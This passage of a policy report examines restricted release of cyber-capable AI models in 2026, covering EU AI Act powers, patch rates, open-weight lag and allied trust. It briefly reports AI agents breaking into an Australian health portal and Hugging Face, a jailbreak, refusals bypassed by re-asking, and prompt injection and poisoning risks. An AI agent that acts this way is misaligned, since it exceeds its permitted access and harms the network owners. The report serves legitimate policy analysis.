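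It is also disputed whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, writes that such models are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act but identifies at least four readings that could cover them. One is that a developer puts an AI system into service when its own staff use it in the EU. Anthropic would then come under the Act if its European employees used a system built on an unreleased model, but perhaps not if only its employees in California did.

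The Commission's position was stronger after Anthropic widened Project Glasswing in June. If the Financial Times' list is right, the new members included organisations in seven EU countries. A company that supplies a model commercially to a Belgian payments network has probably placed it on the EU market, even if it has only a few European customers, because a seller can turn customers away and still be on the market. On that reading, the Commission could have demanded access to Mythos Preview from 2 August.

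The Commission could also argue that some restricted models are already sold under another name. The Act regulates the model, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same one. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, an evaluation of it could plausibly include access without its safeguards, which would show the Commission much of what Mythos can do. No court has ruled on this argument, and Anthropic could reply that the two are separate products.

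The Commission has the weakest case when a developer has no European customers for a model and sells no other version of it in Europe, which is the situation that worried Brussels most in April. The Commission may then have no right to test the model, and a threat to ban it from the EU would be pointless.

Even with a good legal claim, the Commission could clash with the American government. During the American export order in June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give Commission officials access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. If the Commission's powers had already been in force, the company might have risked American penalties for granting access and a European fine for refusing it.

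A successful demand would also give the Commission access only for testing, and Article 92 does not entitle European hospitals or banks to use the model on their own systems.

In May, Regnier said that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos once its powers began, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA got Mythos 5 about five weeks later. The approach of August may have made Anthropic more willing to agree, but the end of the American order also removed an obstacle, and nobody has reported that the Commission formally demanded the model.

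### Is "regulatory caution" a fair description?

European Union law lets officials inspect a company's weights without a log and withdraw its product from 27 countries, but the Commission has so far only asked questions. Commentators often describe the European approach as regulatory caution, which fits the Commission's conduct better than the law. A developer needs no European permit to release a model, and in 2026 it was the American government that ordered a frontier model withheld from Europeans. The events of that year therefore don't fit the idea that Europe stops products that America lets through. Regnier responded to the American order by saying that such emergency measures "should not be discriminatory", Euronews (2026) reports.

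The Commission has practical reasons to move slowly. The powers are new, its team is small, and Bloomberg warns that formal proceedings could worsen relations with Trump, who accuses the EU of targeting American companies. A recall would also take the model away from the Europeans who use it, including those defending computer networks.

### Do the rules keep models out of Europe?

Critics say the rules make Europe less attractive for releasing models. The law firm King & Spalding calls the Act "legislating by hypothesis", because the EU imposed duties before it knew their practical effects, and points out that the Commission missed its own deadline for guidance on high-risk systems. Slaughter and May expects that uncertainty about the Act could delay some features or whole products in Europe, or keep them out altogether. It explains that developers must build some compliance measures into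 the model, and that running a separate model for each region often takes too much computing power. A company then has to change the model for everyone or leave Europe out. Anthropic changed its products worldwide when it introduced a method for marking AI-generated text to comply with a different part of the Act.

The critics' mechanism is plausible, but the main delays of 2026 had other causes. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from the general public in the United States, so European law can hardly have been the main reason. The June suspension followed an American order, and Anthropic was working with Washington on foreign access to Mythos 5.1. The Code may have given Anthropic another reason for caution, since signatories must not place a model on the EU market if they judge the risk unacceptable, but the company has not cited the Code as a reason for withholding Mythos.

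European law has delayed AI products, mostly through rules on personal data. Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant in 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. Italy banned the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek within 72 hours in January 2025, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The authorities did not use the AI Act's model rules in either case. It is too early to conclude that the model rules do not delay products, because the Commission has been able to enforce them for only four months and companies do not always explain why they launch a product late.

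Supporters of the Act answer that Europe would have even less influence without it. Farrell contrasts the EU's legal powers with Britain's approach, which relies on developers' goodwill. What happened in September supports that argument, since Anthropic left AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 and Britain had no legal way to insist on being included. But the EU did not get Mythos 5.1 either, despite its powers.

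CEPS, a Brussels think tank, largely accepts the law as it stands and says the problem is that the EU lacks the means to enforce it. It wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on what developers report. It also describes the EU as "queuing" for access to American models. Farrell would go further and require official authorisation before the release of any general-purpose model with systemic risk. That would give the Commission a say before a model reached European users, but it could cause the delays that critics fear, and it would do nothing about a model whose developer never applied for authorisation.

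Open-weight models are even harder to control. The Italian ban removed DeepSeek's app, but anyone could still download the weights from sites such as Hugging Face. CEPS therefore proposes legal duties for platforms that distribute model weights. These duties could slow the spread of a dangerous model in Europe, but a determined user could still get a copy from a server outside Europe.

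## How long does restricted release protect defenders, and whom does it leave out?

Even with the AI Act, most European hospitals and banks have to rely on others to find and fix flaws with Mythos. Restricted release protects them only if four things are true:

1. Defenders use the model before attackers do.
2. They fix the flaws it finds.
3. The fixes reach the people who use the software.
4. Attackers have nothing comparable until then.

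Anthropic argued in May 2026 that other companies would soon build similar models and that nobody, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. OpenAI makes a similar case in *The Defender's Window*, where its president, Brockman, urges organisations to improve their security now because he expects ordinary attackers to become more capable within months.

### Did defenders get there first?

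Access to Mythos was mostly limited to approved users, but Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group got unauthorised access early on through one of Anthropic's vendors.

Attackers may also not need Mythos to find flaws. Axios notes that researchers can already find many of the same ones without it. According to VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, the security firm AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. The security expert Schneier (2026) goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise, since it found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Still, Mythos's lead in writing exploits is much better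 documented, so exploit writing is probably the main ability that restricted release kept from attackers.

### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

After the first weeks, most Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. But Anthropic's May and June updates don't include a total for the flaws that partners fixed.

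The figures are better for open-source software, because Anthropic scanned it separately and publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first version, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
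| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The May total for possible flaws covers only Mythos Preview, while the November total includes Anthropic's other models.

Six outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the findings by November and confirmed 94% of them. That share includes flaws already reported by others and some that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after such a check. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without one, and some of those may be false alarms. Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report many other confirmed flaws.

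The model's severity ratings have been less accurate than they were in a small sample in April. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical, and agreed that 62% were that serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude put 91.5% of the findings that both it and the maintainers had rated in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

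Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also doubts the number of fixes. In September he found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while its dashboard showed 421. By November he could find 217 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only after a waiting period, which may explain part of the difference. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it benefits if its data looks more reliable than Anthropic's. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws after seven months.

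Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check reports and write patches, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably leaves out the slow cases, since 455 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then were still unpatched.

### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

Defenders would permanently lose their head start once an open-weight model matched Mythos, because attackers could use it without anyone monitoring or blocking them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured how long open-weight models took to catch up with earlier frontier models.

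AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing an unfamiliar program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The gap was wider on longer attacks. In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The four-month figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag.

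AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

More importantly, the study compared the open models with American models released before Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, had planned to release the model's weights at the end of July, less than four months after Mythos Preview, so its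 lag in the test does not show that the gap will last longer than seven months.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Once an open-weight model catches up, it may be cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Opus model. Safeguards were little obstacle, as V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but AISI got past this by asking again.

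### A patching timeline

Suppose, as an illustration with round numbers, that confirming a flaw takes 30 days, writing the patch takes 60, and installing it on all affected machines takes another 120 at a steady rate. We count days from defenders' first use of the model and treat a month as 30 days.

| Model finds the flaw | Patch appears | Machines patched after a 4-month head start | Machines patched after a 7-month head start |
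|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 90 | 25% | 100% |
| Day 60 | Day 150 | None | 50% |
| Day 120 | Day 210 | None | None |

A seven-month head start is just long enough to remove a flaw found on the first day from all machines, but four months is far too short. Neither is long enough for flaws found later, and the models are still finding new ones. If users installed patches in 30 days instead of 120, a flaw found on the first day would be gone from all machines by day 120, which would help as much as three more months of head start.

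An organisation that learns of the first flaw only when the patch appears on day 90 has 30 days left if the head start lasts four months and 120 days if it lasts seven. If it needs 120 days to install the patch everywhere, a four-month head start leaves some of its machines open to attack for 90 days after attackers get a comparable model.

Even this is optimistic, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch. If they have a working exploit a week after the patch appears, the organisation still has vulnerable machines for 113 days after that, however long the head start lasts. An organisation that knew of the flaw from day 30 could use the two months before the patch to find its affected machines, restrict access to them and plan the update.

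### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, show how this can work in practice. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, had known of the underlying weakness since 2024 but had no fix. A researcher at the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to exploit it on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The patch came out 71 days later, on 21 October, compared with 90 days in the illustration. It was released a day earlier than planned because information about the flaws had leaked.

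OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did (quoted in Scribner, *Black October*, 2026). Soon afterwards, on 17 October, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them, four days before the patch. It could not tell how the attacker had learned of them (TechRadar, *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, 2026).

Attackers made millions of attempts once the flaws were public, but three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Many of the published exploits did not work reliably, partly because servers place code at random positions in memory. The difficulty of the attack therefore protected users who were slow to patch more than the head start did.

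Many sites never install the official patch. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the developers no longer supported. PHP 8.1 and older versions got no official fix, though some suppliers adapted the patch themselves.

The wider figures are more reassuring, at least for the first half of 2026. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of reported flaws had risen sharply but the number that attackers exploited had not grown from the year before. The NCSC's rise in reports of AI-assisted attacks came later, in November.

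### Maintainers, untested software and excluded countries

Small teams of open-source maintainers often have to do the repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. A more powerful model would find more flaws for such a team to deal with, but the team would not necessarily have more time.

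Open-source maintainers may benefit more from help with repairs than from access to restricted models. Under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers check findings before maintainers see them, then help write and test the patches. More than 30 projects have signed up, including Python and the file-transfer tool cURL. Maintainers can fix flaws quickly when reports are good. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the team behind aiohttp, a networking library, fixed eight flaws within hours.

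Users of software that no partner has examined gain much less. Fixes to Linux help a hospital that runs it, but they don't fix flaws in the hospital's own booking system. According to Just Security, schools and utilities that cannot afford to replace old systems for which no patches exist are also less protected, and many of them are likely to move to cloud services run by companies with early access. That would probably make them safer, but it would leave a few large companies responsible for much of the world's security.

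Operators in excluded countries can also install patches for software they share with countries that have access, but a bank in Shanghai gets no such help with Chinese banking software unless a Chinese tool such as 360's finds the flaws. Just Security suggests that companies in China and Russia could buy more software from Glasswing members, but that would increase China's dependence on American technology, which Beijing wants to reduce.

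Outsiders also get warnings later. The Russian article *В PHP устранили критическую уязвимость, найденную ИИ-моделями* (2026) lists those who coordinated the PHP fix: the PHP developers, Calif, the security firm Wiz, Cloudflare, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House. It lists no government outside the United States. When the news broke, Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

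But insiders can protect outsiders without telling them about a flaw. Cloudflare switched on filters against the PHP attacks about nine hours before the public announcement, including for customers on its free plan. Such protection depends on insiders keeping the flaw secret. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* argues that when a company breaks an embargo for publicity, customers outside the informed group face "hours of exposure".

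### Would wider access be safer?

Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. The best evidence for widening access comes from Claude Security, one of its ordinary products. In the product's first three weeks, businesses used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The businesses were faster largely because they were repairing their own code. A researcher who spoke anonymously to Axios worried that restrictions would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what attackers will soon be able to do.

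Each additional user also increases the risk of a leak. The unauthorised access through a vendor happened when Glasswing had only about 50 partners. Anthropic cannot take back an exploit that someone has already copied, even if it closes the stolen account. Filters allow wider access at lower risk, but they can also fail, as Fable 5's reportedly did in June.

Wider access would most help organisations that own their code and have the staff to repair it. For shared open-source software, more people searching for flaws would mostly add reports for maintainers who are already overloaded. Exploit writing is the best candidate for continued restriction, because a company can usually repair a flaw without a complete attack. The version of Claude Security that uses a Mythos model takes roughly this approach. An attacker could still submit open-source code that thousands of companies use, then use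 another model to turn the list of flaws into exploits.

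## What has revocable access done to trust among allies?

American models help allied hospitals, banks and cyber agencies defend themselves, but a decision in Washington can cut them off, as happened to every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. In September, Britain's AISI, which usually tests Anthropic's models before release, did not get the newest one. European and British officials now describe their dependence as a security problem and are paying for alternatives. But they had similar worries before 2026 and resumed cooperation with Washington after each interruption, so it is hard to say how much the two episodes changed.

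### What allies expect

Trust is easier to examine as a set of expectations that events can confirm or disappoint. An ally that relies on American models expects that:

- its access will continue;
- Americans who learn of a flaw in its systems will tell it;
- Washington will not use access as leverage in other disputes, for example over trade or regulation.

The June order did not meet the first expectation. Commerce gave no notice and treated Britain and Germany the same as China. Within days, G7 leaders meeting at Évian in France discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allies access despite the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the EU has received no guarantee, even an informal one, of future access to American models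 or advanced chips. On 1 July, however, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU had access to another American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, while it negotiated for Mythos.

Australia had reason to doubt the second expectation. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, and Australian officials disclosed the break-in only on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI has apologised for the break-in and for its delay in telling the Australians. The Australian government now wants a law requiring AI companies to report such incidents to the affected organisation and to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

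OpenAI caused that delay, so it is weak evidence about the American government. It is more relevant that the White House asked developers in September to let American agencies test new models before AISI does. If a model finds a flaw in software that British hospitals also use, American agencies could protect their own systems weeks before the British learn of it, unless the agencies share the finding separately. There is no public evidence that they have withheld a particular flaw. But when developers prepared the PHP fix in October, the published list of those involved included the White House and no foreign government.

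The evidence that Washington uses access to models as leverage over allies is mixed. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. His first request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, which Washington refused. However, nobody has reported that Washington threatened to withdraw a model unless the EU signed.

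Reiners considers European fears of a "kill switch" overblown. He describes the June order as a hasty response to a reported jailbreak and says export controls were the only tool the administration had. He also argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering some of America's most profitable companies to shut off their services. His account of the motive is convincing, but a hospital that loses its tools is harmed whatever Washington intended. Allies could therefore reasonably lose confidence in continued access without believing that anyone had tried to blackmail them.

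### The American case and the allied reply

The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received new models. Asked why, a senior official told Politico that it was "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz* reports that Washington generally opposed sharing a model as powerful as Mythos abroad because it wanted to protect America's lead. American officials also worry about losing control of the technology, and the early unauthorised access to Mythos showed that leaks are a real danger.

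Most governments with such companies would probably want to protect their own systems first. That aim justifies a delay for testing, but is a weak reason to keep a close ally's testers out for longer. The risk of leaks is a better argument against sharing findings with 27 EU governments than against letting one experienced British institute test a model.

Washington has shown little sympathy for allies who want to be less dependent. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, dismissed Europe's plans for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. Reiners points out that Helberg did not discuss why Europeans want that sovereignty. According to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), President Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way in business.

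The European Commission's reply, in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that Europe will otherwise depend on foreign frontier models that "others can suddenly switch off". Regnier welcomed further talks with Washington but said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help design such controls instead of having them "imposed".

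Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that much of the technology the country's security will depend on comes from abroad. He called this "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

British officials were much milder about the White House request itself. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked Anthropic's latest model, but stressed that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The government said only that it was working closely with Washington and that no country could tackle the risks alone. A government that hopes to regain access has good reason to sound calm, so Britain's and the EU's spending and plans are probably better evidence of how much they trust Washington than what their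 officials say.

### The Commission's plan of July 2026

The Commission presented its plan on 7 July, less than a week after Anthropic restored Fable 5. It is to write a "blueprint" with ENISA by the end of 2026 on how developers should give European organisations access to cyber-capable models. The blueprint will set out who should qualify and what security they need, but create no new obligations for developers.

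The blueprint is also supposed to set out what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access. This is a direct response to interruptions like the one in June. Such a plan could help a power company switch quickly to another tool, but it could not restore access to the lost model.

ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also due to open a platform by the end of the year where organisations can test AI on simulated networks. Participants must arrange their own model access and pay their own costs, so the platform will not help a hospital that has no access to Mythos. The Commission will consider having member states buy access jointly. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations.

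Some Europeans think better access would make the problem worse. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla warned that pursuing American models could deepen Europe's dependence on American cloud services, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη και AI* (2026). Jaya Baloo, a co-founder of the security company AISLE, feared that Europe would hand over its digital "crown jewels", because thorough testing might require showing source code to American companies. AISLE sells its own AI security tools, but the concern is legitimate, because a bank that lets an American model search its software must trust the developer with a list of the software's weaknesses.

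### European and British alternatives

The table compares the main efforts to build or test models in Europe and Britain.

| Effort | Money | Timing | How far it could replace American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU research on AI security | €200 million | By the end of the current EU budget, in 2027 | Pays for security tools, not a frontier model |
| European Innovation Council Fund | €100 million for defence technology, including cyber and AI companies | By the end of 2026 | Far too little to train a frontier model |
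| EUROPA consortium | Time on public supercomputers | Recently selected in July 2026 | An open-source model in all 24 EU languages, with no proven hacking ability |
| EU evaluation capacity | Not specified | 2027 | Tests models that others build |
| Mistral's security model | Not reported | In talks with banks in May 2026 | Intended to resemble Mythos, but unproven |
| Britain's Sovereign AI programme | £500 million | Launched in April 2026 | Supports several companies |
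| Cosine's Lumen Sovereign | Support from Sovereign AI | Due in late 2026 | A coding model, whose hacking ability is unproven |

The Commission admits that building its own frontier models would cost Europe hundreds of billions of euros, only part of which could come from public money. The €200 million for security research is at most a thousandth of that cost. The Commission has proposed a new fund for large technology investments, but in July it was still consulting member states and the European Investment Bank about it.

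Mistral, the French AI developer, is the best-known European alternative. Semafor reported in May that it was in talks to supply European banks with a security model similar to Mythos. The talks suggest that banks wanted a European supplier, but they do not show that Mistral could match Anthropic.

Anthropic says that Mythos's hacking skill came largely from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so Cosine's Lumen Sovereign may also be good at finding software flaws if it really is a frontier coding model. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* lists BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems among the institutions that have signed up to help shape Lumen Sovereign, but it also acknowledges that the British public sector still relies heavily on American technology.

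Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that Europe lacks cheap electricity, data centres and the salaries that attract top researchers. They warn that breaking with American suppliers before fixing these shortages would produce a "strategically hollow autonomy". Britain has similar difficulties. According to the Carnegie Endowment, its industrial electricity costs three times as much as America's, and 80% of its working data-centre capacity is in London.

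### Britain's October measures

Britain has had more success at using frontier models than at building them. Two government pilots with frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible vulnerabilities in public systems, and Narayan announced on 12 October that he would extend this work. He also said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If fixes stay that fast, they will protect public services whichever country's model finds the flaws.

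The government also promised to consider amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The announcement would not have helped AISI in September, since it does not require developers to let AISI test their models.

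Narayan confirmed that day that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports him saying that Britain had worked with the White House to keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. So Britain regained its access through diplomacy, and Washington could ask developers to withhold it again.

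### Could Europeans use Chinese models instead?

Neither Washington nor Beijing can take away an open-weight model that a European bank has already downloaded. The Commission's plan urges organisations to use AI that is already available, particularly open-source models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Reiners thinks models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi may prove "irresistible" to Europeans because they perform about as well as American ones and cost much less.

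That overstates what they can do for security work, since even Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits. But defenders can do a lot with a weaker model. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, and Opus 4.6 had already found hundreds of previously unknown flaws.

CEPS warns that Chinese open models have weaker safeguards. It cites tests by Palo Alto Networks in which users could easily get around the safeguards on DeepSeek's R1, but R1 dates from January 2025 and may not reflect newer models. Weak safeguards mostly matter because they help criminals, who can download the models whether or not European banks use them. A model that rarely refuses may even be better for a bank checking its own code.

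An attacker can also hide instructions in emails or files that the bank lets the model read, and a model that is easy to manipulate may follow them. A developer could also have trained a model to overlook certain flaws, and the bank could not discover this by inspecting the weights. The Commission's plan lists both risks, known as prompt injection and model poisoning, among those that organisations must assess. The bank can reduce them by running the model on an isolated machine and having staff check its suggestions.

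A Chinese model is therefore a realistic backup for finding and fixing flaws, but a poor replacement for Mythos or Astra. It would not make Europe independent of the United States, because the most capable chips for running it are American designs and the EU has no guaranteed access to them. Chinese developers could stop publishing their weights, which would leave Europeans with models that soon became outdated. Relying on a Chinese model would also be politically difficult, since the EU calls China a "systemic rival" and France and Germany want new powers to close European markets to Chinese goods.

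### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain is also seeking international rules on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN on 22 September that AI would be central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. He wants countries to agree on "a single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

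Burnham gave more detail on 30 November. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* lists human control, transparency, independent verification and wide benefits among his principles. He hopes to reach an agreement by the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. His model is Britain's use of the G20 to coordinate new financial rules during the 2008 financial crisis, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. The article adds that few people know what form the agreement would take and that it would need the consent of Washington and Beijing.

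The United States has already secured support for a different approach. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that in September every G20 member endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which call for industry-specific rules and discourage new AI regulators. G20 leaders are due to adopt them formally in Florida in December, just as Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Burnham could still seek common standards for existing regulators to apply, but a new international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with these principles.

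Independent verification is probably the most useful of Burnham's principles for allies. If every G20 government agreed that outside testers should examine new models before release, AISI would have a stronger claim to access than it had in September. But the United States would have to accept this limit on its discretion, and a voluntary agreement would not stop it from changing its mind.

### Did trust fall in 2026?

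European and British plans for more independence predate the June order, and some predate Mythos. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament from October 2025, discussed Britain's sovereign AI capability under a security strategy published in June 2025. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the Sovereign AI Fund on 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Commission published its Tech Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. According to Reiners, American export controls on chips had already increased support in Europe for reducing dependence. The June order therefore did not prompt these programmes, although it may have made them easier to fund.

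Cooperation also continued. The EU joined Pax Silica within weeks of losing access to Anthropic's best models, and ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. In the week of the dispute over AISI, Britain and the United States announced a defence partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Notizie.it's *G20 2027*. This cooperation does not prove that trust was intact, because a government with no good alternative may cooperate with a partner it trusts less. The defence partnership also covers military technology, on which the two countries have worked together for decades.

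The best evidence that 2026 changed something is that the Commission is now planning for the possibility that a foreign government withdraws a model, and that Viola made guaranteed access his main request in Washington. According to Reiners, the EU and Canada are also seeking more bargaining power and alternatives to American AI. These steps suggest that officials became less confident that access would continue, but they are much weaker evidence that officials expect Washington to use a model as a weapon against them.

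A large fall in trust is plausible but unproven. A survey of officials or companies before and after June would help separate the effect of the order from older worries, as would a government contract that moved from an American supplier to a European one because of the order. Some companies may only be adding suppliers. BT, for example, joined Project Glasswing to use Mythos and is also helping to shape Lumen Sovereign.

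## Can the United States and China trust each other about AI incidents?

American allies worry about losing access to American models, but China has no official access to lose. Its problem with Washington is whether either government would believe the other if an AI agent from one country entered the other's network by accident. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but two months later it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would respond to a report.

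### An accident that looks like an attack

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own using software tools such as a web browser. If an agent breaks into a network, the defenders see much the same traces as a human hacker would leave. They may be able to follow these to a rented server, and perhaps to the company that rented it, but they cannot tell from the traces whether anyone intended the break-in.

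Knowing where a model was made also does little to identify who used it in an attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, so its use in an attack is weak evidence that the attackers work for Beijing.

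Even a developer may not know at first what its agents have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that they were probably responsible until 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. For about a week, OpenAI could not have told Hugging Face that the attack was an accident. Anthropic also learned of its models' three break-ins only afterwards.

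In Australia the delay was much longer. An OpenAI agent broke into the government's Medicare data portal in June, and officials disclosed it on 23 September, at least 12 weeks later. OpenAI's own delay was probably shorter, because those 12 weeks include any time before the company noticed the break-in and any time the officials took to go public. In the Austrian case, however, the company's leaders reportedly knew for weeks before it confirmed what had happened.

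Australia is a close US ally and has little reason to suspect an American attack. If the agent had entered a Chinese government portal instead, Chinese investigators might have had evidence of an American intrusion for weeks without an explanation. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this kind of case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He thought it was unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking, and said a hotline might help.

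### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. During the visit, Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and said they could discuss the subject because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* notes that China's account of the meeting also called for better use of communication channels, including military ones. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

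By September the talks had turned to a channel for AI incidents. The two sides discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. China Daily described the exchanges as candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

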